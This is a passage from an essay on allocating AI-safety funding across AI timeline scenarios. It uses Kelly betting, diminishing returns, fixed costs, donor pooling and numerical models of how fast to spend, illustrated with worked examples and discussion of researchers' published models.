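| Short | 50% | $29.7 million | 2.5 |
| Medium | 30% | $39.6 million | 1.1 |
| Long | 20% | $29.7 million | 1.0 |

The donor should give all $1 million to the short programme. Even after that, another dollar there is worth only about 3% less than the first. Following the Kelly split of $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000 would do about 28% less good.

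The biggest funding gap can be in an unlikely scenario. If the other funders had overreacted to the same news and moved to a 70/20/10 split, the next dollar would do 2.8 times as much good in the long programme as in the short one, even though long timelines have only a 20% chance. A small donor therefore needs to know what others fund at least as much as they need a good forecast.

This advice can go wrong when many donors follow it at once. Suppose the field spends $100 million, split 30/40/30, and 60 donors with $1 million each read the same accounts in January. If they all give to the short programme, the split in millions becomes 90/40/30, but the best split of the $160 million is 80/48/32. If they gave one after another and could see the previous gifts, they would reach the best split even if each donor gave to only one programme.

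Donors can easily make a similar mistake with investments. Suppose 100 donors with $1 million each supply all of a field's money. If only one of them can bet on the 60% coin, that donor should stake the whole $1 million, because it is far less than 20% of the field's money. But if all 100 can bet on the same flip and each reasons this way, the field has a 40% chance of losing everything, so each should stake only 20%.

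Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that even small donors mostly own similar assets, so their fortunes rise and fall together with the stock market. Tomasik (2013) illustrates this with a charity that relieves one unit of suffering per dollar up to $100 million and 0.9 units per dollar after that. It has $110 million when markets are high and $90 million after a crash. No single donor is large enough to change how much suffering an extra dollar relieves, but an extra dollar relieves more after the crash, when donors with risky investments have less to give.

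Christiano and Tomasik still favour more risk than most investors take, because they expect returns to charity to diminish more slowly than returns to personal spending. Both make an exception for start-ups. One company's success is partly independent of how other donors are doing, so altruists can bear that risk better than ordinary founders can.

### How fast returns diminish for a whole field

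If other donors' money moves together with one's own, the right split depends on how fast returns diminish for the whole field. Tomasik guesses that $1 billion would be worth at most 300 to 500 times as much to him as $1 million, because he already struggles to find excellent charities with budgets of $1 million. This is still a very mild decline in returns, equivalent to an eta of about 0.1 to 0.17 in the constant-eta formula from the allocation rule. At that eta, the example funder would put 95% or more of its money into the short programme.

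Tomasik doesn't apply this to everything, however. He thinks donors should be close to risk-neutral about large charities that can expand easily, but far from risk-neutral about start-ups. A start-up's first funding decides whether it exists, and its first few employees may be much better than the next ones. Most timeline-specific programmes are closer to start-ups. He also thinks donors should spread money across young projects to learn which ones work.

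The economist Philip Trammell has argued that altruists should tolerate only slightly more financial risk than ordinary investors. He starts from the finding that most individuals' eta is well above 1 and asks why charity should be different. He considers this a weak starting point, but better than assuming logarithmic utility. He rejects the long-run growth argument for the same reason Demski does.

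Trammell also rejects Cotton-Barratt's argument that research has logarithmic returns. He thinks that assuming problems are spread evenly over orders of magnitude of difficulty amounts to assuming the conclusion. Even if the number of solved problems did grow with the logarithm of spending, the good done would follow the same curve only if each solution were worth about as much as the last. His criticism of the theory seems right to me, but it doesn't affect the data on diminishing returns.

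Peter Favaloro, who worked on these questions at Open Philanthropy, replied that returns seem to diminish more slowly when a funder can choose among many causes. Returns to each project may fall sharply, but the funder then moves on to the next one. He cited Open Philanthropy's low eta for GiveWell. Trammell agreed that variety matters and could cut eta by more than half. But he thought the GiveWell figure measured the wrong thing for investment decisions. It shows how returns fall if GiveWell's donors spend more while everyone else's spending stays the same, whereas in a market crash everyone has less. Favaloro doubted that the spending that matters most to the world's poorest people, such as government services, foreign aid and subsistence farming, moves much with the stock market from year to year.

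GiveWell's kind of estimate is closer to what a funder needs to divide grants between timelines, because a revised forecast doesn't make other funders poorer. But it may lead them to move money in the same direction, and the funder then has to allow for that.

In Trammell's simple model of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), every extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion, as it might if each new safeguard had an independent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Eta therefore starts at zero and rises in proportion to spending. If each $100 million halves the risk, eta is about 0.2 after $30 million, 0.7 after $100 million and 2.1 after $300 million.

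For the three programmes with equal initial risks, the best split under this model depends heavily on the field's total spending. It is 87/13/0 with $100 million and 47/32/21, which is close to Kelly, with $500 million. A field that is still small may therefore be right to concentrate its spending, and should spread it out as the field grows. The halving figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one for AI safety, so the model can't show which of these positions the field is in today.

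### FTX and the linear view

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, had used billions of dollars of customers' deposits, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. He had been one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, and organisations that had planned around his money lost it almost overnight.

One bad outcome, such as the collapse of FTX, can't refute linear utility. Someone with linear utility who repeatedly stakes everything on a coin with a 51% chance of winning expects to end up with nothing in nearly every case, and accepts this because the winnings in the few remaining cases are enormous. FTX also lost the deposits of customers who had not agreed to the bet, and taking their money would have been wrong whatever the value of another dollar to charity. It is hard to know whether Sam Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk led to the fraud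 or only made it easier to justify.

The collapse does illustrate how badly the small-donor argument fits a very large donor. For an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 2% of the money in the field. A donor with 1% of that money can stake their whole fortune, but one with 30% should stake less than 7% of theirs. Bankman-Fried reasoned as if he were the smaller donor when he was closer to the larger one.

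His losses also came at a bad time. Cryptocurrencies and technology shares fell sharply in 2022, including the volatile assets behind Good Ventures, the foundation that Coefficient Giving advises. Trammell points out that money kept in safe bonds would have been unusually useful that year. This would have been true even without the fraud, because the field's largest donors had made similar bets.

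### Betting less than Kelly

Professional gamblers often stake only a half or a quarter of the Kelly amount, a practice called fractional Kelly. Zvi calls 25% to 50% of Kelly the sane range for someone who can't replace a lost bankroll. One reason is that betting less gives up little growth. On the 60% coin, staking 10% instead of 20% keeps three quarters of the growth rate. In the simulations Ziemba reports, half Kelly cut the median result from about $17,300 to $8,000 but raised the chance of finishing ahead from 87% to 95%.

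A second reason is that gamblers don't know the true odds. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 60%, but the gambler estimates it at 50% half the time and 70% the other half. With full Kelly he stakes either nothing or 40%, and his wealth shrinks slightly on average. With half Kelly he stakes either nothing or 20%, and his wealth grows by about 1% a flip. *Never Go Full Kelly* draws on work by Baker and McHale, which finds more generally that the fraction of Kelly should be smaller when the estimate is noisier relative to the apparent advantage.

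Demski objected in the comments that a good forecaster should correct the probability first and then bet full Kelly. That works in this example. If the gambler knows how noisy his estimates are, he should revise each 70% estimate to 60%, and full Kelly on 60% gives the same 20% stake. The post itself recommends something similar, which is to average one's own forecast with the market's. Someone who believes 70% when the market is at 50%, and trusts both equally, ends up at 60%.

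A funder that spends its whole budget has no cash to hold back, so this version is more useful. Suppose the example funder now believes 50/30/20, while forecasters it trusts as much as itself still believe 30/40/30. The average is 40/35/25, so with log value the funder should move $10 million into the short programme instead of $20 million. Averaging matters more when returns diminish slowly. With an eta of 0.25, the short programme's share would be 58% instead of 87%.

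But the funder should average its probability with other forecasters' only once. If its 50% estimate already accounts for their views, averaging again would make it respond too little. Fractional Kelly here means using better probabilities, though it is sometimes treated as a general reason for caution.

### Investments that pay off if AI comes soon

Besides choosing which programmes to support, the funder can practise mission hedging, which means choosing investments that will leave it with more money in the scenario where money is most useful. A funder that thinks its work matters more if AI comes soon might buy shares in AI companies and chip makers, on the theory that they will rise sharply in that case.

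Suppose a funder has $100 million in reserve, thinks AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and can bet on early arrival at even money. If its work has the same leverage in both cases and value is logarithmic, the bet doesn't help, because it makes the funder richer in one case and equally poorer in the other. If leverage is twice as high when AI arrives early, the funder should stake about $33 million. It would then have $133 million if AI arrives early and $67 million if it arrives late, the same two-to-one ratio as the leverage.

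AI shares may rise most when the market becomes convinced that transformative AI is close, and by then the funder may have little time to spend the profits. Tomasik notes that charities can't grow instantly, even if they receive millions of dollars at once. If work funded that late does only half as much good as the same work done earlier, the early scenario loses its advantage and the funder shouldn't bet at all. If it does 40% as much good, the same calculation gives a bet of about $11 million on AI coming late.

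The problem is work finished after the important decisions are made. Under log value, higher salaries alone wouldn't change the best hedge, just as payouts don't change the best bets in Kelly's horse race.

It is also somewhat unclear which way to hedge. Trammell notes that an AI-driven boom could mean that capabilities are advancing dangerously fast, which would make safety work more valuable. But it could also mean that AI is working well and under control, and that the worst outcomes are less likely. Some of the worst outcomes might also arrive before investors could sell their shares.

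A small donor should look at what the field's other donors already own before investing. Much of the money for AI safety comes from people who became rich through technology companies, so the field's combined investments may amount to a large, unplanned bet on AI. In that case, a donor with 1% of the money might do more good by holding bonds.

A hedge is worth more if organisations are ready to use the money when it comes. A funder could pay now for a few small teams with experienced managers and keep the AI shares to pay for their expansion. Without those teams, the funder would only be starting to recruit when the profits came.

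## How fixed costs turn small changes in belief into switches

The allocation rule assumes that the first dollar in a programme does the most good. This assumption fails when a programme has a fixed cost, because spending achieves nothing until that cost is covered. A small change in the probability of short timelines can therefore be enough reason to close a whole programme.

### A $10 million budget and two programmes

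A hypothetical funder has $10 million a year and two possible programmes, one for short timelines and one for long. Each programme needs $3 million a year before it produces any output. Beyond that, its output is the square root of its additional funding in millions, so returns diminish with an eta of 0.5. A programme's output counts only if its scenario happens, and p is the probability of short timelines.

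A funder that runs both programmes pays the fixed cost twice and has $4 million left to divide. The allocation rule divides it in proportion to p² and (1 − p)², and the expected output is

√(4 × (p² + (1 − p)²)).

A funder that runs only the short programme pays the fixed cost once and has $7 million left, so its expected output is p × √7.

If p is 50%, splitting gives 1.41 and concentrating gives 1.32, so each programme should get $5 million. But splitting is better only when p is between about 46% and 54%. At 53.5%, the long programme should still get about $4.7 million, but at 54.5% it should get nothing. Without the fixed costs, the same one-point change would cut its budget by about $200,000.

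The funder doesn't have to react the moment p crosses the threshold, because the two options are almost equally good there. Staying split loses about 2% of expected output when p is 55% and 9% when p is 60%. The funder can therefore reasonably wait for firmer evidence before closing a programme, particularly since switching takes time and money.

However, mistakes about p reduce output more than they would under the gradual rule. If the evidence supports 50% but the funder believes 56%, it closes the long programme and loses 6.5% of its expected output. With no fixed costs, the same mistake would reduce expected output by 0.7%.

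This assumes that the $3 million is due every year. If it is a one-off startup cost, a funder that has already opened both programmes can't get the money back by closing one, so it should shift its budget gradually. The threshold then applies only to opening new programmes.

### What changes with a larger budget

For a budget B and a fixed cost F, the funder should split as long as the more likely scenario has a probability below

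1 / (1 + √(F / (B − 2F))).

This is above 50% only if B is more than three times F. So a funder with $9 million or less should never split that money between two programmes that need $3 million each, even if the scenarios are equally likely. The table shows how the range widens as the fixed cost falls or the budget grows.

| Budget | Fixed cost of each programme | Split while p is between | Long programme's budget just before it closes | Share of total budget |
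|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $3 million | 46% and 54% | $4.7 million | 47% |
| $10 million | $1 million | 26% and 74% | $1.9 million | 19% |
| $100 million | $3 million | 15% and 85% | $5.9 million | 6% |

The $100 million funder can shift money gradually between programmes across nearly the whole range of reasonable beliefs about timelines. When it closes a programme, it moves only 6% of its money. The $10 million funder has to choose between them unless it can lower the fixed cost, which it might do by running the long programme inside an existing organisation and sharing an office, lawyer and finance staff. If this cut the fixed cost of each programme to $1 million, the funder could keep both open until p reached 74%.

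The same calculation applies to the China programme of the funder with $100 million and three programmes. Suppose that programme needs $25 million a year before it produces anything, the other two have no fixed costs, and eta is again 0.5. At the old probabilities of 30/40/30, the China programme is just worth running, with a budget of about $45 million. At the new probabilities of 50/30/20, the funder should close it, which raises expected output by about 9%. Keeping it open would be worthwhile only if its fixed cost were below about $10.5 million. Even a large funder faces an all-or-nothing choice about a programme whose fixed cost is a quarter of the funder's total budget.

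A donor who adds money to a programme that someone else already runs doesn't face this problem, because the programme's fixed cost is already covered. The threshold matters to a funder that would have to start the programme or sustain it alone.

### S-shaped returns and minimum viable scale

Real programmes tend to have S-shaped returns, which rise slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. They rarely produce nothing up to some exact amount of spending and then start abruptly. *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns* (Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2008) works out how to divide a budget among projects with S-shaped returns. It gives the example of vaccination, where the first few doses barely slow an epidemic and further doses add little once most people are immune. It also cites a study of 4,274 lines of business in which the chance of getting a patent rose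 along an S-curve as research spending grew.

In one example, a full budget makes a project certain to succeed, half the budget gives it a one in three chance, and a quarter gives it only about 5%. A funder who has two scenarios to prepare for but enough money for only one full project should spend it all on the more likely scenario. If the probability of one scenario rises from 49% to 51%, the funder should switch the whole budget to that scenario.

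They also define minimum viable scale exactly, as the budget at which a project's average benefit per dollar is highest, and prove that a funder with no more than the smallest such budget should fund a single project. In the square-root model, this scale is twice the fixed cost, or $6 million. A funder choosing among many equally promising programmes should run about as many as it can afford at that size, which is 17 for the $100 million funder. The $10 million funder can afford one and two thirds, so it does best by running two programmes slightly below that size.

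The best plan can also change abruptly as the budget grows. If two projects have identical S-shaped returns, a funder may do best to give everything to one until the budget reaches a certain size, then halve that project's funding to start the other. Bobtcheff and colleagues give an example in which the projects differ, pairing a small project with one that needs twice the money for 1.8 times the benefit. As the budget rises, the funder should start with the small project, drop it for the large one, and later fund it again. An organisation could therefore lose a grant because its funder became richer, even though nobody's view of its work had changed.

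*Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on how these curves affect giving, points out that the usual advice to give wherever the next dollar does the most good fails when programmes have fixed costs. It suggests instead, roughly, that if a project is worth funding at all, it is worth a significant amount of funding.

### Does AI safety have an S-curve?

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, model the chance that advanced AI goes well as an S-shaped function of the whole field's "preparedness", which combines safety research with influence over AI developers. A funder on the flat left part of the curve gains little from extra preparedness. In the model, a funder with a large budget does best by spending right away to reach the steep part, while one with a small budget does best by saving to reach it later.

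But an S-curve in preparedness doesn't have to mean an S-curve in money. They also report how the model's measure of success changes with the funder's starting capital, which they assume is $4 billion. It is 0.04 with $40 million, 0.09 with $400 million, 0.32 with $4 billion and 0.67 with $40 billion. Each tenfold increase adds more than the last, but each extra dollar adds less. Going from $40 million to $400 million raises success by about 0.05, while adding another $3.6 billion, ten times as much money, raises it by only about 0.23. This is partly because they assume that doubling research spending in a year produces 1.23 times as much new research. The inputs are guesses, some of which Cook says took him five minutes, but the results show that a field can have a threshold for success and still give a funder no reason to concentrate its money.

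Uncertainty about where a threshold lies can also make returns smoother. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an earlier post in the same series as Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour*, considers a problem that stays entirely unsolved until spending reaches some amount, and is then completely solved. If nobody knows that amount even to the nearest factor of ten, each doubling of spending adds roughly the same chance of success.

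Suppose the $10 million funder faces one such problem in each scenario. If it knew that each would take exactly $10 million to solve, it could fund only one. If each might take anything from $1 million to $100 million, with every order of magnitude equally likely, spending $10 million on one problem gives a 50% chance of solving it, and spending $5 million gives a 35% chance. The funder should then split its money while p is between about 24% and 76%. At 76%, the problem in the less likely scenario still gets $2.4 million. Just above that, it gets nothing, because the first $1 million spent on either problem achieves nothing.

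The post gives a known minimum cost as a case where its approximation fails. A funder usually knows roughly what a director and an office cost, but is much less sure how much research a safety problem will take. The uncertainty therefore smooths out the research threshold but leaves the organisation's fixed cost in place.

### Choosing among all-or-nothing projects

When projects can't be funded in part, allocating a budget becomes a knapsack problem, in which items have different sizes and values and the goal is to choose the most valuable set that fits in a bag of limited size. *Solving knapsack problems with S-curve return functions* (2009) covers the version in which each item's value rises along an S-curve as more money is spent on it.

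The $10 million funder might have these three projects to choose from.

| Project | Scenario | Cost | Value if the scenario happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short | $6 million | 25 |
| B | Long | $5 million | 14 |
| C | Long | $5 million | 13 |

If p is 51%, B and C together have an expected value of 13.2 and A has 12.8, so the funder should choose B and C. If p rises to 53%, A is worth 13.3 and the other two 12.7, so the funder should drop both long projects and fund A alone, even though the remaining $4 million is too little to fund anything else on the list. A small change in budget can also change the best choice. At 50%, an extra $1 million would let the funder choose A and B instead of B and C, raising the total expected value from 13.5 to 19.5.

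*Concave and convex altruism* suggests estimating each project's expected value per dollar at the amount of funding it needs, funding the best one that fits the remaining budget, and repeating. At 50%, this rule of thumb picks A, which has the highest value per dollar, and misses the better pair. This funder's budget is too small for the rule, which the essay recommends only to funders whose budgets are much larger than the cost of a typical project.

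*Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* (Udell and Boyd, 2014) shows that problems of this general kind are NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. One of its examples is a first-past-the-post election, where votes are useless to a candidate who doesn't get enough to win.

The exact answer matters less to a large funder. Udell and Boyd's *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints* (2014) compares the best all-or-nothing choice with the best choice if projects could be partly funded for a proportional share of their value. If the projects share a single budget, the shortfall is at most the value of the most valuable project, however many projects there are. The intuition is that a funder can fund projects in order of value per dollar, leaving only the last one partly funded.

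For the $10 million funder at 50%, the ideal is worth 18.1 and the best real choice 13.5, so it loses a quarter of the value. A funder with $100 million and ten copies of each project to choose from could fund all ten copies of A and eight of B, which would use its whole budget and lose none of the value. When p moves from 51% to 53%, the larger funder keeps the same projects, whereas the smaller one has to replace its entire portfolio. If the larger funder's projects varied more in quality, as real ones do, a larger change in p would usually lead it to add or drop a few at a time.

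*Two-stage stochastic algorithm for solving large-scale (non)-convex separable optimization problems* (2026) restates the general result that the gap disappears as the number of participants grows, provided the number of shared constraints doesn't grow with it. That condition could matter in practice, because projects that compete for experienced managers as well as money share two constraints, and the loss can then be as large as the combined value of the two most valuable projects.

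### One researcher and a field of a thousand

Careers are hard to divide, so each researcher or founder may have to pick one date to plan for, as simeon_c advised. But if people differ enough, their all-or-nothing choices add up to a gradual change. In a hypothetical field of a thousand researchers, each person's productivity at work for short timelines is between a quarter and four times their productivity at work for long ones, with people spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale. Each person does whichever work has the higher expected value.

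When p is 50%, 500 of the thousand people choose each kind of work. By the time p reaches 51%, about 14 people have switched, and by 55% about 72 have. These are the people who were nearly indifferent at 50%. The group shifts gradually without anyone having to divide their time. If all thousand had the same skills and ignored each other's choices, they would all switch when p passed 50%.

80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, recommends thinking about careers in this way. Its *Doing good together* suggests that members of a community list the community's best opportunities, work out the ideal division of people among them, and then ask what each person can do to move the community toward that division. It gives the example of someone with a medical background who thinks AI is a bigger risk than pandemics. On their own, they might retrain in machine learning. In a community that needs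 both kinds of expert, they may do more good by working on pandemics.

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, the AI safety researcher Krakovna (2017) makes a similar case for research teams. Nobody knows what future AI systems will look like, so she wants different teams to work under different assumptions, which makes it more likely that some of those assumptions will be right. In a talk, Cotton-Barratt (2017) also argued for spreading resources across several AI scenarios. Tomasik considers two altruists who hope to get rich through start-ups, each of which has a 3% chance of success. The chance that at least one of them makes a fortune to give away is 3% if they join the same start-up, but almost 6% if they join separate, unrelated ones.

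However, a team with the right assumptions also needs enough people to use them, and a field that spreads its people across ten scenarios could leave that team far too small. Spreading out makes sense once the most likely scenario already has enough people that one more would add noticeably less.

Specialisation also makes it harder to change course later. 80,000 Hours accepts some loss of flexibility, preferring a community of experts to one in which everyone keeps their options open. If specialists don't move, the field can adjust only through newcomers. If 300 of the thousand researchers work on short timelines, and 150 people join the field each year and all do the same, the share working on short timelines rises from 30% to 39% after one year and passes 50% in the third. That might be fast enough to prepare for AI in the 2030s. If the AI arrives before 2030, the adjustment would take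 nearly all the remaining time, and some established researchers would have to switch.

### Pooling money and agreeing to specialise

Small donors can pool their money to cover a fixed cost, most simply through a shared fund. 80,000 Hours gives the example of EA Funds, which combines many small donations and can therefore pay for more research into where to give.

A donor lottery does something similar without a permanent fund. *Creating donor advised fund lottery* (2016) explains that donors can exchange a small gift for a small chance of directing a large one. If ten donors with $1 million each enter one, the winner directs $10 million, enough to meet the $3 million fixed cost of either programme, which none of them could meet alone. Only the winner has to do the considerable work of finding a good project.

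This gamble suits donors below a threshold. *Concave and convex altruism* describes a funder whose returns rise so steeply with scale that it should accept a one in three chance of doubling its money and a two in three chance of losing it all. A donor lottery offers better terms, since the donors as a group lose only the cost of running it.

*Conditional donations* proposes that donors instead attach conditions to their gifts, for example by giving to one charity only if its total donations pass a certain amount, and otherwise to another. Five donors with $1 million each could promise their money to a long-timelines programme if the promises reach $5 million, and to an existing short-timelines programme if they don't. None of them would then risk paying part of a director's salary without enough money from the others to hire one.

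Larger funders can pool too. If two funders have $10 million each and p is 55%, either one acting alone should fund only the short programme. If both do so through the same organisation, it has $17 million left after its fixed cost, and the expected output is 2.27. If they instead pool their $20 million, they should give about $11.4 million to the short programme and $8.6 million to the long one, for an expected output of 2.66. The pool should keep both programmes open while p is between 32% and 68%, whereas either funder alone should do so only between 46% and 54%.

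The two funders can get almost the same result without combining their money. If they agree that one will pay for the short programme and the other for the long one, the expected output is 2.65. With ten such funders and $100 million between them, five should back each programme when p is 50%. When p reaches 55%, one of the five backing the long programme should switch to the short one. That funder moves all of its money, but the field as a whole moves only 10%.

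Pooling everything has drawbacks. 80,000 Hours notes that a few decision-makers bring less diversity of opinion, and that combining many people's judgements is usually more accurate. It would like to see more funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, because Coefficient Giving already provides most of the movement's funding. Funders who agree to specialise can keep their decisions separate, but each has to know what the others will do.

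The agreement also requires one funder to keep paying for a programme suited to the scenario it considers less likely. If the two funders share the same aims, the one backing the long programme has a reason to keep to the agreement as long as p stays below about 64%. Moving all its money to the short programme would, by its own estimates, reduce the total expected output.

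## Numerical models of how fast to spend

The $100 million that the example funder divides among its programmes would usually come from an endowment. If the endowment is $1 billion, the funder spends 10% of it a year. News about timelines can change the best spending rate as well as the best way to divide the money among programmes.

### Investment returns and the risk of being too late

Money the funder keeps this year earns a return and can pay for more work next year. But if transformative AI arrives in the meantime, safety work may come too late. Suppose investments return 5% a year and there is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within the year. A dollar held back becomes $1.05 with a probability of 90% and is useless otherwise, so it is worth 94.5 cents on average. The funder should spend it now, unless it has already spent so much this year that the next dollar would do noticeably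 more good next year. These diminishing returns are why the funder shouldn't spend everything at once, and also why it shouldn't put everything into one scenario.

Economists solved a general version of this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* starts from a model that Frank Ramsey published in 1928, in a form due to Trammell. If money earns a return of r and the funder discounts future good at a rate of d a year, the best share of the endowment to spend each year is

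(r × eta − r + d) / eta.

When eta is 1, the returns cancel and the best spending rate is d. Patient philanthropists, who favour investing for decades before giving, argue that d should be very small. They see no reason to care less about people just because they live later, so they discount only for practical risks, such as a foundation losing its money or its purpose. After a quick look at long-lived institutions, Trammell tentatively estimated that risk at 0.5% a year. A funder with an eta of 1 and no other reason to discount would then spend 0.5% of its endowment a year.

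A yearly chance of transformative AI adds to d, because safety work is useful only if it is done before the AI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10% a year, the probability that there is still time shrinks by 10% each year, which has the same effect as discounting at 10%. The table shows the best spending rates when investments return 5% and the other risks add 0.5%.

| Yearly chance of AI | Eta = 0.5 | Eta = 1 | Eta = 2 |
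|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nothing yet | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| 3% | 2% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 16% | 10.5% | 7.8% |
| 20% | 36% | 20.5% | 12.8% |

In the top left cell, waiting another year is always better, so there is no best time to start. The 3% row is close to the 2020 forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that gave a 50% chance of AI with human-level generality by 2043. As in the allocation rule, the faster a funder's returns diminish, the less it should react to new timelines. When the yearly chance rises from 10% to 20%, the best rate rises by 20 percentage points if eta is 0.5, but by only 5 if eta is 2.

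The full probability of AI arriving belongs in d only if money becomes useless afterward, either because everyone is dead or because nobody lacks anything. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* treats it as likely that AI could continue using accumulated resources to do good. It therefore gives a wide range for AI's contribution to d, from 0.1% to about 3% a year.

The formula also assumes that one funder pays for everything. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) studies funders who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, only the impatient funders spend early on, and only the patient ones spend later. Two funders who disagree only about timelines would be in much the same position. The one who expects AI early would spend now while the other saved, so the field would have funding in both periods even if they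 never discussed it.

### A 2021 model that never spent more than 5% a year

Most timelines put little probability on the next few months, more on the years around the most likely date, and less after that, so a constant yearly chance describes them poorly. When the chance varies, the formula no longer applies, and finding the best schedule requires a computer.

Michael Dickens, a donor, built a numerical model in 2021 to test the intuition that shorter timelines mean funders should spend faster. The funder in his model starts with a fixed sum and decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. It doesn't know when the AI will arrive or how much research will be enough. If the research falls short, everyone dies. Otherwise, the funder gets value equal to the logarithm of its remaining money.

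With a median date around 2050, which was typical of expert surveys at the time, the best spending rate peaked at about 3% a year and fell once the median date had passed. With a median a century away, the funder spent nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even with a median ten years away, it spent only 5% a year in the first decade and 1% to 2% afterward.

The model supported the intuition, but the rates were low. Dickens acknowledged that the model was wrong in many ways, such as assuming that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. He trusted it mainly as a check that the intuition didn't come from misunderstanding compound growth.

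### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer built a much more detailed model in 2022. In it, a single funder controls all the money for AI risk and tracks three stocks: money, research and influence over AI developers. With Cook and Corlouer's best-guess inputs, the stocks change each year roughly as follows.

- Money grows by its investment return and falls by whatever the funder spends.
- Research grows by (research spending)^0.3 and loses 3% of its existing stock as old results become irrelevant.
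- Influence grows by (influence spending)^0.2, multiplied by a factor that rises with existing influence and another that falls as competition increases. It also loses about 25% of its existing stock.

The exponents of 0.3 and 0.2 correspond to an eta of 0.7 for research spending and 0.8 for influence. Influence has a half-life of less than three years, because contacts at one company are worth little if another company builds the AI. Influence also gets more expensive. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015 and would eventually buy only 2% as much.

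Research and influence together determine the field's position on the model's S-curve. They are imperfect substitutes, so a field with excellent research and no access to developers is badly prepared. The funder wants to maximise the chance of success averaged over all possible arrival dates, discounted by a further 2% a year for other catastrophes and unknown risks.

Cook and Corlouer looked for the best schedule using optimal control, a branch of mathematics for choosing a whole path over time. This extends the allocation rule from scenarios to years. Under the best schedule, the funder can't gain by moving a dollar from research to influence, or from 2025 to 2030, after accounting for the interest it would earn by waiting. They had to solve the equations numerically, and the method doesn't always find the best possible schedule.

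The table gives the average spending rate they found for 2022 to 2030 and the gain in utility over a funder that spends 2% a year on research and 2% on influence forever. Safety is "easy" if AI arriving immediately would have had a 25% chance of going well, "medium" if 10%, and "hard" if 4%.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year (gain 38%) | 18% a year (gain 18%) | 15% a year (gain 12%) |
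| Medium | 30% a year (gain 39%) | 12% a year (gain 15%) | 10% a year (gain 12%) |
| Hard | 35% a year (gain 12%) | 8% a year (gain 6%) | 5% to 6.5% a year (gain 2%) |

They estimated that the field was then spending at most 3% a year, so nearly every cell implied a large increase in spending. In each case, about half the money went to research and half to influence. The figures are less precise than they look. For example, the gain in the middle cell is 15% in their table but about 30% in their discussion of the same case.

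Timelines affect the best spending rate more when safety is hard. Moving the median timeline from 2040 to 2030 raises the rate from 18% to 25% if safety is easy, and from 8% to 35% if it is hard. A funder facing a hard problem starts on the flat part of the S-curve. With decades to go, it can save up to reach the steep part, but with only eight years it has to try at once. Two funders with the same timelines could therefore respond very differently to the same forecast if they disagree about how hard the problem is.

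Starting with 10% more money raised utility by 5%, and starting with 50% more raised it by 22%. Moving from a constant 4% to the best schedule in the middle cell was therefore worth more than a 10% larger endowment but less than a 50% larger one.

Cook and Corlouer also looked for cases where the funder should plan for a timeline it considers unlikely. In their model, a funder that expects AI soon was only occasionally right to save for the unlikely case that it comes late, a strategy some people prefer because they think nothing can be done in so little time. Saving was right only if the chance of success was very low at first, steep gains were within reach later, and the discount rate was low. Conversely, even a funder with a median forecast of 2050 could be right to spend heavily now, if research can't replace influence and influence is about to become much more expensive.

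In Cook and Corlouer's alternate model, the funder's resources include skills, people and trust as well as money. The funder chooses when to stop building these up and "crunch", which means using them for work that helps immediately. The best rate of crunching was 5% to 10% of capacity a year when the median arrival date for AI was 2030, and at most about 3% with later medians. Crunching peaked after the most likely arrival date, which one reader found so counterintuitive that he wondered if it was a reason to reject the model. Cook and Corlouer explained that capacity grows quickly, at a rate they set at 40% a year falling to 20%, and that waiting another year is worthwhile as long as capacity grows faster than the probability of arrival declines. Dickens got a similar result when he adapted his own model to labour, with no direct research until 2050. Both results depend on a movement growing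 very fast for decades.

### A late warning and a problem with units

The results in the table assume that the AI arrives without notice. Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", a period just before arrival when the funder knows the date. Utility rose by 36% if the funder could spend 10% of its money during a six-month warning period, and by 56% if it could spend 20% over a year.

The best spending rate before a warning was higher when the funder counted on getting one. A likely reason is that later research in the model builds on earlier research, so doubling the research done before the warning makes research during the warning period about 23% more productive.

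Trammell thought the model was broadly on the right track for anyone who could allocate the field's whole budget, but he found mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. One was that the value of spending after the warning, compared with spending before it, depended on the unit of money. Cook and Corlouer raised research spending to the power 0.3 in normal times but only 0.05 after the warning, because they expected late money to achieve little. If research spending of $400 million a year is measured in millions, 400^0.3 is about 6.0 and 400^0.05 is about 1.35, so spending after the warning produces less than a quarter as much research as the same spending before it. If it is measured in billions, 0.4^0.3 is about 0.76 and 0.4^0.05 is about 0.96, so spending after the warning produces about a quarter more.

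Cook replied that the error doesn't affect the main results, because they assume no spending after a warning, and that working in millions at least kept the effect in the intended direction. He planned to fix the error by using the same exponent throughout and multiplying late returns by a constant. His reply is a fair defence of the table of spending rates, but the size of the 36% and 56% figures still depends on an arbitrary choice of unit.

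Trammell's other objection is harder to address. A funder with only part of the field's money has to consider how other funders and AI developers will respond, which turns the problem into a game that quickly gets too complicated to solve. Cook thought treating the field as one actor worked well enough, since its funders share the goal of avoiding an AI catastrophe.

### Why one model gave 5% and the other 35%

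Both models put a value on being ready before AI arrives, but they value the money left over differently. It is worth nothing in Cook and Corlouer's model, whereas in Dickens's the funder can still use it to do good after a friendly AI arrives, so each dollar spent on research is a dollar the funder can't use later, even if there is no time left to invest.

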